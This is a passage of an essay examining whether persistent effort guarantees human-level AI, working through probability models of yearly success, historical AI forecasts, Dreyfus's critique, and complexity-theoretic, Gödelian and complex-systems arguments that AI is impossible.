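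Suppose the chance of success is 2 per cent every year. The chance of failing for a century is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of succeeding within a century is about 87 per cent. With unlimited time success is certain, though it is not guaranteed by any particular date. Persistence works here because the yearly chance of success stays the same. That might be true if there were too many good ideas to use up.

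Now suppose that people try the best ideas first, and the chance falls as *h*(*t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². It is 25 per cent in the first year, 11 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. Each factor in the product can be rewritten as

1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² = *t*(*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)²

and when these are multiplied together nearly everything cancels. The chance of failing for *n* years is (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which gets closer and closer to one half. So people who never give up, and who have a real chance every single year, still have only a 50 per cent chance of ever succeeding. Nearly all of that comes in the first ten years.

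Extra effort could make their success certain again. Suppose they put *t* + 1 times as much effort into year *t*, and the yearly chance rises in proportion, to 1/(*t* + 1). Those fractions add up to infinity, so success is certain. Effort that grows by the same amount each year is enough, and the computing power devoted to AI has grown much faster than that. This is a good reason to take premise 4 seriously, but only if doubling the effort comes close to doubling the chance.

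The same fractions appear in Davidson's forecast, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely, which makes the chance of failing in all of the first *t* years exactly 1/(*t* + 1). Davidson rejected the rule because it implies that AI had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in its first year. One of his own versions starts at 1/300, and after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + *n*).

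After 65 years of failure, the yearly chance of success has fallen only from 1/300 to 1/365. Davidson concluded in 2021 that the failures were not strong evidence that success was far off. Anyone who thought success by 2036 very unlikely must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, or have had some other evidence. His central estimate of the chance of success by 2036 was 8 per cent. He deliberately ignored how close existing programs had come, and the results of 2026 make his estimate look much too low.

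Davidson's fractions also add up to infinity, so his model makes success certain in the long run, but only because it assumes from the start that the chance of success is above zero. He therefore added a 10 per cent probability, or 20 per cent in his most pessimistic version, that the goal is unreachable.

To see what such a doubt does, take someone who is 80 per cent sure that the goal is reachable, at 2 per cent a year if it is. Seventy years of failure have a probability of 0.98⁷⁰, or 0.243, if the goal is reachable, and are certain if it isn't. The person should now put the probability that it is reachable at

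(0.8 × 0.243) / (0.8 × 0.243 + 0.2) = 0.49

or about 49 per cent. The chance of success in the next year has fallen too, from 1.6 per cent to 1 per cent. Persistence can't remove this person's doubt by going on longer, and each failure makes the doubt a little stronger.

| Yearly chance | Success within 10 years | Within 100 years | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every year | 18% | 87% | 100% |
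| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 45% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 2% every year if the goal is reachable, and 80% sure that it is | 15% | 69% | 80% |

Failure can also make the next attempt more likely to succeed. In Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, someone looks for a document that has an 80 per cent chance of being in one of a desk's eight drawers. After *n* empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all is (8 − *n*)/(10 − *n*), which falls to one third when a single drawer remains. Meanwhile, the chance that it is in the *next* drawer rises from one tenth to one third. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) pointed out in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* that people find this combination strange. It arises because the searcher is running out of drawers. Nobody knows how many possible approaches to AI there are, so researchers can't take the same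 encouragement from a failed one.

It can even be right to continue a search that never succeeds. Benkert and Letina (2024), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, modelled a researcher who repeatedly chooses which of several projects to invest in, at most one of which can succeed. They proved that if the search is worth starting, it is worth continuing until it succeeds, but there is a positive probability that it never will. So someone could agree with Moravec that people should keep trying to build intelligent machines, and without contradiction deny that they are bound to succeed.

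### Alchemists and tree-climbers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that the AI researchers of the 1960s were persisting with a method that had almost no chance. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) found that dramatic early successes in several parts of the field had led to confident predictions but very little further progress. Translation was his clearest example. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. By then, the dictionary's inventor called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim".

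The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained that researchers went wrong by assuming, after solving many problems quickly, that only a few were left. The ones they had solved were the easiest. He called this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a name Dreyfus later adopted. People commit it when they treat early progress as proof that the same path leads to the goal.

In 1963 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology on AI, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, Dreyfus wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Each branch brings the climber nearer to the moon, but he can get no closer once he reaches the top of the tree. Dreyfus asked whether AI was in this position, or whether it was more like accelerating towards the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last.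 If AI is like the climber, its current method has no chance of success in any year, however much effort goes into it. If each gain is merely harder, the yearly chance of success shrinks, and whether persistence guarantees success depends on how fast it shrinks.

The alchemists also had an early success. They distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and then spent several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. Feigenbaum and Feldman had asked whether there was any reason to suppose that machines would never match human intelligence, and answered "None whatever", because nobody had shown that there was an insurmountable hurdle. Dreyfus parodied their passage by having a fifteenth-century alchemist defend the search for the philosopher's stone in the same words. The parody works very well because knowing of no barrier gives people who don't yet understand chemistry little reason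 to expect success.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because no alchemist had ever seen lead turn into gold, while AI researchers know that brains produce intelligence. But Dreyfus thought that brains process information in ways that digital computers can't, and that serious progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort".

As Dreyfus noted, people did eventually turn lead into gold, by working on the nucleus of the atom. The alchemists were right that it could be done, but no amount of effort with furnaces and acids would have done it. A defender of persistence can reply that people who keep trying also change their methods. That is true and makes the persistence argument much easier to defend, but "keep trying" then includes abandoning a method and starting again with another, which is more or less what Dreyfus was telling the researchers to do.

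An early step can be evidence that a path leads to the goal, if people would have been less likely to manage that step on a path that leads nowhere. People can climb trees whether or not trees lead to the moon, so climbing one is no evidence that they do. In 1926 Robert Goddard launched a rocket that rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees. But theorists of spaceflight had already worked out that liquid fuels would be a great help in leaving the Earth, and nobody had ever flown a rocket that burned one, so Goddard had removed an obstacle that people knew about in advance.

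Dreyfus listed obstacles for AI. He wrote that good chess players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, using vague impressions of the whole position, and then count out the possible moves. He thought digital computers could do the counting but not the zeroing in, and he expected little from them at chess or Go. For translation that depends on context and the recognition of varied and distorted patterns, he entered "None" as the kind of program that could do the job.

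Deep Blue got around this obstacle in chess by counting out on an enormous scale. That didn't work for Go, which has far more possible moves. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by using trained networks to pick out promising moves and a search to examine them. This is close to Dreyfus's account of how people play chess. Trained networks also translate in context and recognize distorted patterns, and they all run on digital computers.

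If Dreyfus had been right about digital computers, these successes would have been impossible, so they are much better evidence than a climb up a tree. Suppose the person whose confidence had fallen to 49 per cent after seventy years of failure sees a result that is four times as probable if the goal is reachable as if it isn't. Their confidence would rise to about 80 per cent, undoing the effect of all seventy years. But this reply covers only the obstacles people have thought of. The mechanical dictionary also removed a known obstacle, and the translators then ran into others that nobody had foreseen.

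In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert fairly criticized Dreyfus for treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program, and Dreyfus lost.

Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, was more impressed. He judged that Dreyfus's criticisms of the methods of the 1960s were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by those methods. On this reading, Dreyfus was partly right, because programs made of hand-written rules did stall, and trained networks, a very different kind of program, got past the obstacles. But he was wrong that people would have to wait for a different kind of machine, because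 trained networks run on digital computers.

### What a date adds

No number of failures can refute the claim that people will *eventually* build an intelligent machine, because they might still succeed later. A proof that the goal is unreachable would refute it. Dreyfus admitted that people who want to carry on "cannot be refuted", since anyone can justify continuing research that has had an early success. One success would refute the claim that people will *never* build such a machine, but no observation could confirm it.

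Failures can still make eventual success less probable, but how much less depends on the success rate people expected. Someone who starts out 80 per cent sure that the goal is reachable, and expects a 10 per cent chance of success each year if it is, should be only 0.25 per cent sure after seventy years of failure. Someone equally sure at the start who expects a 0.1 per cent chance each year should still be 79 per cent sure. Someone who names no rate never has to change their mind, which is why forecasts with dates are valuable: they commit the forecaster to something like a rate.

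Minsky's forecast of 1967 gave the field a generation, and he wrote that he was "convinced" of it. Suppose that a generation is thirty years and that "convinced" means 90 per cent sure. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, then

(1 − *h*)³⁰ = 0.1

and *h* is about 7.4 per cent. At that rate, the chance of failing for the fifty years up to 2017 was only about 2 per cent. This is strong evidence that Minsky's rate was too high. It says much less about whether the machine would ever come, because a person who had expected 1 per cent a year would not have been surprised at all.

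A more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a 1970 Life magazine article, Darrach quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would be a genius. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

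Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser shows that there are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project that Darrach described, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that Darrach wrote about demonstrations he had never seen. The article misspells the name of the robot, Shakey, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without help, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Three to eight years is also hard to reconcile with the "generation" that Minsky had allowed only three years earlier.

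Minsky later said that he had really agreed with McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of either man saying this before the late 1970s, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. Nobody could prove such a wide forecast wrong any time soon, because counted from 1970 it runs until 2370.

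Other forecasters of the time did commit to dates. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so in eight years his date had moved sixteen years later. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and one would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true, and the theorem took 39 if one counts the algebra conjecture of 1996, or 69 if one waits for the Riemann hypothesis. Simon was badly wrong about the dates but right that computers would do both.

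The famous quotations also make the field look more confident than it was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 32 per cent expected them in twenty to fifty years. The largest group, 42 per cent, thought such machines were more than fifty years away, and they were right.

Historians have little other evidence. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published forecasts by individuals and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collection contains only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz, and all three extrapolate from computing power. Muehlhauser drew no strong conclusions from the pattern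 of dates, which seems wise. Tao's guess of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis was 24 years too late, which contradicts the claim, sometimes based on this record, that AI forecasts are always too early.

### From "we are computers" to "inevitable"

Some people conclude, without giving any dates or rates of progress, that machine intelligence is inevitable. Mark Halpern discusses a clear example in *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (The New Atlantis, 2006). In 1991 the psychologist Robert Epstein organized the first Loebner Prize contest, in which judges typed messages to hidden partners and tried to tell the programs from the people. One program convinced five of the ten judges that it was human, and three judges took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. Epstein concluded that "the sentient computer is inevitable". His reasons were that "We're sentient computers,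 after all" and that people who doubt new technology usually end up looking foolish.

If people are computers, sentient computers are possible, since billions of them already exist. But we can't infer from this how likely engineers are to build one in any given year, or whether those yearly chances add up to enough to guarantee success.

Epstein's remark about doubters doesn't show that enough effort guarantees success, because people remember the sceptics who laughed at aeroplanes and forget the ones who were right about perpetual motion. The word "sentient" also makes his claim stronger than the persistence argument, which leaves open whether machines feel anything.

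Epstein later described three ways machine intelligence might appear within a few decades, in his introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008). He was more confident in those that required less understanding from the builders. Brilliant programmers might discover the rules that underlie intelligence, which he called "unlikely". Clumsy programmers might make machines that learn and evolve, which was "very possible". Or poor programmers might build hardware so powerful that it could scan a brain and copy its functions, which was "inevitable".

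He was right to prefer learning machines to the discovery of rules. But he gave no argument that copying the brain, though possible, was certain to succeed. He also admitted that, after trying an early conversation program nearly four decades before, he would have guessed that truly intelligent machines were just around the corner. "I was wrong," he wrote, but he still had "no doubt" that they would arrive fairly soon.

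Halpern thought that many AI researchers saw only two choices, believing in thinking machines or returning to the Dark Ages. He recommended a third, agnosticism, which meant accepting that nobody had achieved artificial intelligence and that we "have no idea if we ever will". This was a reasonable reply to Epstein in 2006. But people who don't know whether a goal is reachable can still revise how likely they think it is as attempts succeed or fail, and there is far more evidence now than there was then.

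Halpern was also less agnostic than he claimed, since his views imply that we will probably never build an intelligent machine. Earlier in the same essay, he argued that machines contain only the preserved thought of people. He refused to call a machine intelligent unless it was independent of its makers' genius, and he thought that even the most impressive machines would probably never become so.

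The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to that passage in a March 2006 blog post, *Alan Turing, moralist*, arguing that one could say the same of the brain, whose intelligence might be only a leftover from a billion years of evolution. If inherited design disqualifies a computer, it ought to disqualify us too. Halpern could answer that evolution had no intelligence to pass on, so the brain's intelligence must be its own. But then an unintelligent process has produced something intelligent, and he would need to explain why training a network could never do the same.

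Aaronson also disputed how Halpern decides who is thinking. Halpern settles the matter before a conversation starts, by whether the participant is human. Aaronson replied that he has direct evidence only of his own mind. He assumes that the people who comment on his blog are thinking because their comments are witty and perceptive, and he saw no reason to change his mind if one of them turned out to be a robot. He saw Turing's test as a moral plea to judge others by what they do rather than by an inner essence that nobody can observe. He admitted that he had no non-circular argument for this principle.

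Aaronson's reply does not support Epstein's use of the word "inevitable". When a reader asked whether AI researchers had given up on building a machine that could pass the test, Aaronson compared the task to proving P ≠ NP, one of the great open problems of computer science. He wrote that the better people understand either problem, the smaller the steps they hope to take towards solving it.

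## Arguments that no amount of effort could succeed

Aaronson mentioned P ≠ NP only as an example of a very hard problem. Other researchers have used complexity theory, the field it comes from, to argue that people can't build a human-like mind however long they try. If they are right, the chance of success in any year is so small that the total chance over many years is still practically zero.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

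Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, which a machine could in principle carry out. But they deny that anyone can build such a machine in practice, and they direct their argument at the claim that success is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a procedure that finishes in a realistic time, and they set out to prove that no such procedure exists.

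They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to produce a human-like program by machine learning under ideal conditions. Ingenia can freely collect examples without errors, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and can be sure that a suitable program exists.

The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that behaves appropriately with a probability of at least

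(appropriate behaviours / possible behaviours) + *ε*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of bits it takes to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of a program that acts at random, and *ε* is the improvement over that rate that Ingenia has to achieve. *ε* may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate and that *ε* is 1/*n*². For situations of 100 bits, the program has to act appropriately 1.01 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent.

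Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is *intractable*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in *polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in about a tenth of a millisecond for *n* = 50, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 13 days. For *n* = 100, the times are one millisecond and 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster would let the 2ⁿ method handle only ten more bits in the same time.

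A hundred bits is about a dozen letters of text, and human situations involve far more information. In an announcement on ScienceBlog, van Rooij pointed out that people in a conversation may need to recall something they said fifteen minutes earlier or heard half a lifetime ago. Van Rooij concluded that "there will never be enough computing power".

The proof connects AI-by-Learning to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of *n* bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must determine which of the two is true.

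Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", let it produce a program, and test that program on new strings. If the program gets 600 out of 1,000 right, which coin flips would match less than once in a billion attempts, then a perfect program must exist. If the method fails repeatedly, then almost certainly no perfect program exists. So a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.

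But Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, a result that van Rooij and colleagues take from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so the theorem depends on the assumption that no polynomial-time method solves every problem in NP, even if the method may make random choices and occasional errors. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that computer scientists widely believe both assumptions but have proved neither.

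Van Rooij and colleagues write that any AI people build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" and "wrong in exponentially many situations". They argue that dividing the work into parts, as Moravec and Minsky recommended, would not help, because anyone who could quickly build the parts and fit them together would have solved the whole problem. They add that people who find an AI very human-like aren't testing it critically enough. This makes the researchers' argument hard to refute, since they can treat any good result as a sign of a bad test.

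### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, noticed that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. If one replaced "human-like intelligence" with "recognizing the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled pictures, the same reasoning would imply that nobody can learn to do it, though trained networks have done it since 2012. It would also imply that nobody can learn to tell whether a picture is darker than medium grey.

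The mistake comes from using one symbol for two things. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the symbol stands for examples of human behaviour. In the proof, it stands for any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones scrambled by a secret code. A method could learn human behaviour and fail on the scrambled examples, but solving Perfect-vs-Chance requires a method that works on everything a computer can generate efficiently. So the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have believed since the 1980s.

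Van Rooij had stressed that the proof covers only examples that a computer can generate efficiently. Guerzhoy answered that this restriction excludes far too little. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences, but a computer can efficiently generate any amount of gibberish. So although Ingenia's perfect data make the task easier than the real one, having to succeed on examples that no human would ever produce makes it harder.

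An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. 3-SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers three alternatives. It is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly solve the cases in which every condition offers only two alternatives. Showing that human behaviour is one of the hard cases would require studying its structure, which the proof leaves out.

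It also leaves out the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some patterns to others before seeing any data. No bias is best for every problem, but the right one can make a particular problem much easier. The networks that first did well on ImageNet applied the same test at every position in a picture, which helps because a cat can appear anywhere. Nobody has shown that a similarly good bias for human behaviour is impossible, and children presumably have one, since they learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years.

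Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that really is unlearnable. People can encrypt a message with pen and paper, for example, and no machine can learn to predict the result if the key is secret. But no person could predict it either, so we would learn little about intelligence from the machine's failure. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour, which is enough to defeat the theorem as an argument against persistence.

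In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy added an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that talk as we do is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he thought it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. This argument is less convincing, because evolution didn't learn from examples of human behaviour, so AI-by-Learning could be intractable even though evolution succeeded. Observers would also find themselves on a planet where the unlikely event had happened, however rare such planets were.

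### What the refuted hypothesis changes

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* states that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In the same month, Anthropic published another refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose algorithm has a running time with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

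The theorem about AI-by-Learning doesn't depend on this hypothesis, because it assumes only that NP-hard problems have no polynomial method. A method that took 2 to the power of √*n* steps, for instance, would refute the hypothesis without being polynomial. It would solve a problem of size *n* = 100 in a millionth of a second instead of 40 trillion years, but at *n* = 10,000 it would need 40 trillion years again. P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so the theorem's assumption has not been refuted.

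How much one can infer from the word "intractable" has changed. Van Rooij and colleagues infer an "astronomical" need for time and data from the lack of a polynomial method. NP-hardness alone never justified that inference, because some functions outgrow every polynomial extremely slowly. For example, *n* to the power of log log *n*, with logarithms to base 2, is about nine billion steps at *n* = 1,000, which would take nine seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

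A version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that covers random choices would have filled this gap. It implied that the time needed to solve any NP-hard problem grows at least as fast as 2 raised to some fixed root of *n*, which soon becomes astronomical. Drawing that conclusion now requires a weaker hypothesis that the new algorithms don't refute, and a reason to believe it.

The refutation doesn't bring human-like machines any closer either. To use a fast method for 3-SAT on another problem, one has to translate that problem into 3-SAT, which may make it larger. If the translation turns *n* variables into *n*², a method that takes 2 to the power of √*n* steps on 3-SAT takes 2ⁿ steps on the original problem, and the advantage disappears.

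A proof that P = NP would matter much more, because it would show that the theorem's assumption is false. Hirahara and Nanashima show in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* that even if NP were easy only in a weak sense, there would be an efficient method for predicting any sequence that a program can generate efficiently. A proof that P ≠ NP would strengthen the theorem, but the theorem still wouldn't be about human behaviour.

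### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

The mathematician Roger Penrose doubts that thinking is computation. In a February 1990 review of *Mind Children* in The New York Review of Books, he complained that Moravec treated it as "almost a foregone conclusion" that a powerful enough computer could do what brains do. He conceded that Moravec's forecast "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one" for someone who accepted this, but he thought people knew too little about the brain to extrapolate from the retina.

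Penrose described two alternatives to Moravec's view. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could simulate a brain, and control a robot just as a person would, without being conscious. This is compatible with the persistence argument, which leaves open whether machines have experiences. Penrose himself held that the physical action of a conscious brain is partly *noncomputational*, so that no program can simulate it on any computer of the kind we now understand. His view threatens the persistence argument because it implies that Moravec was waiting for the wrong kind of machine.

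Moravec tried to make the computer view plausible with a story about a robot surgeon. The surgeon simulates a patient's brain one layer at a time, lets the patient compare each simulation with the original, and removes the tissue once the patient can't feel a difference. Penrose replied that the patient might notice less and less because each step removed more of the patient. The story also assumes that a program can do the work of each layer, which is the point in dispute.

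The review refers readers to Penrose's book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) for his reasons. His best-known one develops an argument that the philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961, and Against Professional Philosophy's *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) defends a version of it. In outline:

1. Take any program that prints statements of arithmetic and never prints a false one.
2. By a method that Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931, one can construct a statement *G* about numbers that is true exactly when the program never prints *G*.
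3. If the program printed *G*, then *G* would be false, and the program never prints anything false. So it never prints *G*, and *G* is true.
4. We have just seen that *G* is true, so we know something that the program can't print.
5. We can do this for every such program, so no program matches human mathematical thought.

The mathematics in the first three steps is correct. The standard reply is that in step 4 we know *G* is true only if we know that the program never prints anything false. We may know this about a simple program, but a program equivalent to a human mathematician would be so complicated that nobody could tell by looking at it that it never went wrong. Mathematicians make mistakes, so a program equivalent to one would make them too, and its statement *G* might then be false. In general we can prove only that *G* is true *if* the program is consistent, and a program that can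 handle enough arithmetic can prove this conditional statement too.

People have similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that does not show that they are more intelligent than he is. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies Gödel's result to language models but accepts that the same limit holds for human reasoning, if human reasoning is a finite formal system. Penrose denies that it is, but we cannot tell from his argument whether he is right.

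Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, argues that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of thought is beyond computers. Computer scientists generally accept such proofs about other problems, such as the proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt, but no argument about human thought has won similar acceptance.

The online essay *Paradigms for computation* argues that computers' progress in mathematics makes it fairly clear that Penrose and Lucas were wrong, though it is too early to call them refuted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute them, because it is written in Lean, a formal system to which Gödel's theorem applies, and nothing in it goes beyond what that system can prove. But even if people have a noncomputational ability, a computer evidently didn't need it to help settle a question that mathematicians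 had been unable to answer for 167 years.

Even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers could still succeed. In the review, he wrote that a proper simulation would have to use the same physical action that underlies consciousness. That action takes place in every living brain, at body temperature, so engineers might learn to use it. His argument would then refute Moravec's forecasts, which were about computers, but not the claim that engineers can reproduce the results of a physical process.

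### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reject that claim. They are strict materialists, but in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) they argue that a machine with human-level intelligence is mathematically impossible. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reconstructed their argument. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, presents it, it goes roughly like this:

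1. AI consists of making mathematical models of what the human brain does.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) use *complex system* to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and whose range of possible states keeps changing. They base the mathematical core of their case on *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over all possible histories.

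They illustrate the opposite with a gamble. In each round, a player's money grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent, with equal probability. On average it grows by 5 per cent a round, so after 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an average of about $13,000, because a few of them win enormous amounts. But a typical player wins half the rounds and loses half. Each pair of a win and a loss multiplies this player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, which leaves about 50 cents after 100 rounds.

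Machine learning also depends on averages. A network that does well on its training data is guaranteed to do well on later data only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because new situations keep arising that no sample of past ones could represent.

But the gamble is easy to model, as the calculation shows. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems are different. If so, non-ergodicity can't be the whole reason nobody can model them. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that a machine will fail. People have no guarantee that what they learned yesterday will work tomorrow, yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. As materialists, they have to accept that at least one kind of physical system has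 it.

They also answer Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. This is a good objection to simulating a brain particle by particle, but hardly anyone proposes doing that. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and would not predict an open environment. But a machine that behaved exactly like one person's brain would be as intelligent as that person, and people can't predict an open environment either.

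Rapaport separates two meanings of "cannot" in the claim that people cannot model a complex system. It may mean that mathematicians know of no suitable method, or that no such method could exist. He thinks the book asserts the stronger claim but supports only the weaker one. The stronger claim needs a proof, but the book appeals instead to the opinions of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. The 2026 paper doesn't supply a proof either. In it, Landgrebe and Smith describe the models as unobtainable in practice and say they don't think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics.

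Rapaport's more important reply is that a builder may not need a perfect model. Every model leaves things out, and is useful partly for that reason. A balloonist, for example, doesn't track individual gas atoms. Rapaport notes that the book's standard for self-driving cars is the reliability of a mathematical proof, when having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be enough. People also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, so a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range.

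Landgrebe and Smith argued in the book that approximate models fail because their errors grow exponentially. This is a serious problem for long forecasts, but not for a machine that keeps correcting its estimates with new measurements. Suppose a car's estimate of its position is off by 1 centimetre, and the error doubles every two seconds. After 20 seconds without a new measurement, the estimate will be off by about 10 metres. If the car measures its position to the nearest centimetre every second, the error never gets much above 1.4 centimetres.

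Landgrebe and Smith also distrust the tests on which AI models have done well. They cite OpenAI's audit of a popular programming test, which examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. About 82 had serious flaws, and leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Memorized solutions inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed problems lowered them because correct answers were marked wrong.

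Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad tests don't prove their case. They predict that on constantly renewed tests, machines will fail to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". This prediction has already failed in mathematics, since no training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open environments they have in mind.

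Rapaport compares people who argue that AI can't succeed to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He writes that a rocket can get there, and that people may still need a ladder to climb into it. Dreyfus's tree-climber is a useful warning, because someone can know that ladders aren't the only way up without knowing how to build a rocket. In 2022 Rapaport claimed only that there was no known logical or mathematical reason why AI won't succeed. That could be true even if the chance of success in any given year were very small.

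## Will the effort continue?

Even if no theorem rules out machine intelligence, someone has to keep working on it and funding it. Premise 4 of the persistence argument is that effort and means will keep growing. This is a claim about what governments, companies and researchers will choose to do, so nobody can check it by studying brains or algorithms.

The argument fails without it. A constant 2 per cent chance of success each year makes success certain for people who never stop trying. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone gives up for good. The chance that they ever succeed is then

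0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.67

or 67 per cent, though the problem is no harder than before. If they gave up for ten years and then started again, they would only succeed later. AI has been through at least two famous collapses of funding, so it matters a good deal which kind of interruption these were.

### Lighthill and the expert systems

The mathematician James Lighthill, an authority on fluid flow, wrote the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1972) on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science. He aimed only to describe how the field looked to a lay person who had spent two months reading about it. He approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he was much harsher about attempts to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence, the goal Minsky and Moravec cared about.

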